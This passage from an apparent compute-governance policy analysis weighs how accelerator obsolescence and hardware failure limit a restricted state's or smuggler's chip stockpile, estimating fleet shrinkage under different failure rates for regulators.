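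Slower obsolescence increases the owner's reward from a hardware attack that succeeds late more than it increases the danger to rivals. If a state keeps 100,000 old accelerators running while the world's total doubles every ten months, its share still falls to 8% of its former level in three years. Depreciation therefore still provides most of its protection if the regulator wants to preserve a lead, although the state has good reason to finish the attack. The falling share provides no protection when the aim is to prevent a particular use, such as training above a fixed threshold.

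For a restricted owner, physical failure may eventually matter more than obsolescence. Even Oak Ridge, a government laboratory working directly with Nvidia, struggled to find enough replacements for a discontinued board, and a smuggler can't ask the manufacturer for help. Without replacements, a fleet of 100,000 chips would shrink to about 94,000 in six years if 1% failed each year, and to about 57,000 if 9% did, the annual rate derived from Meta's interruptions. The owner could slow the losses by running the chips cooler, since heat was the main cause of failure on Titan, and could reuse parts from dead servers.
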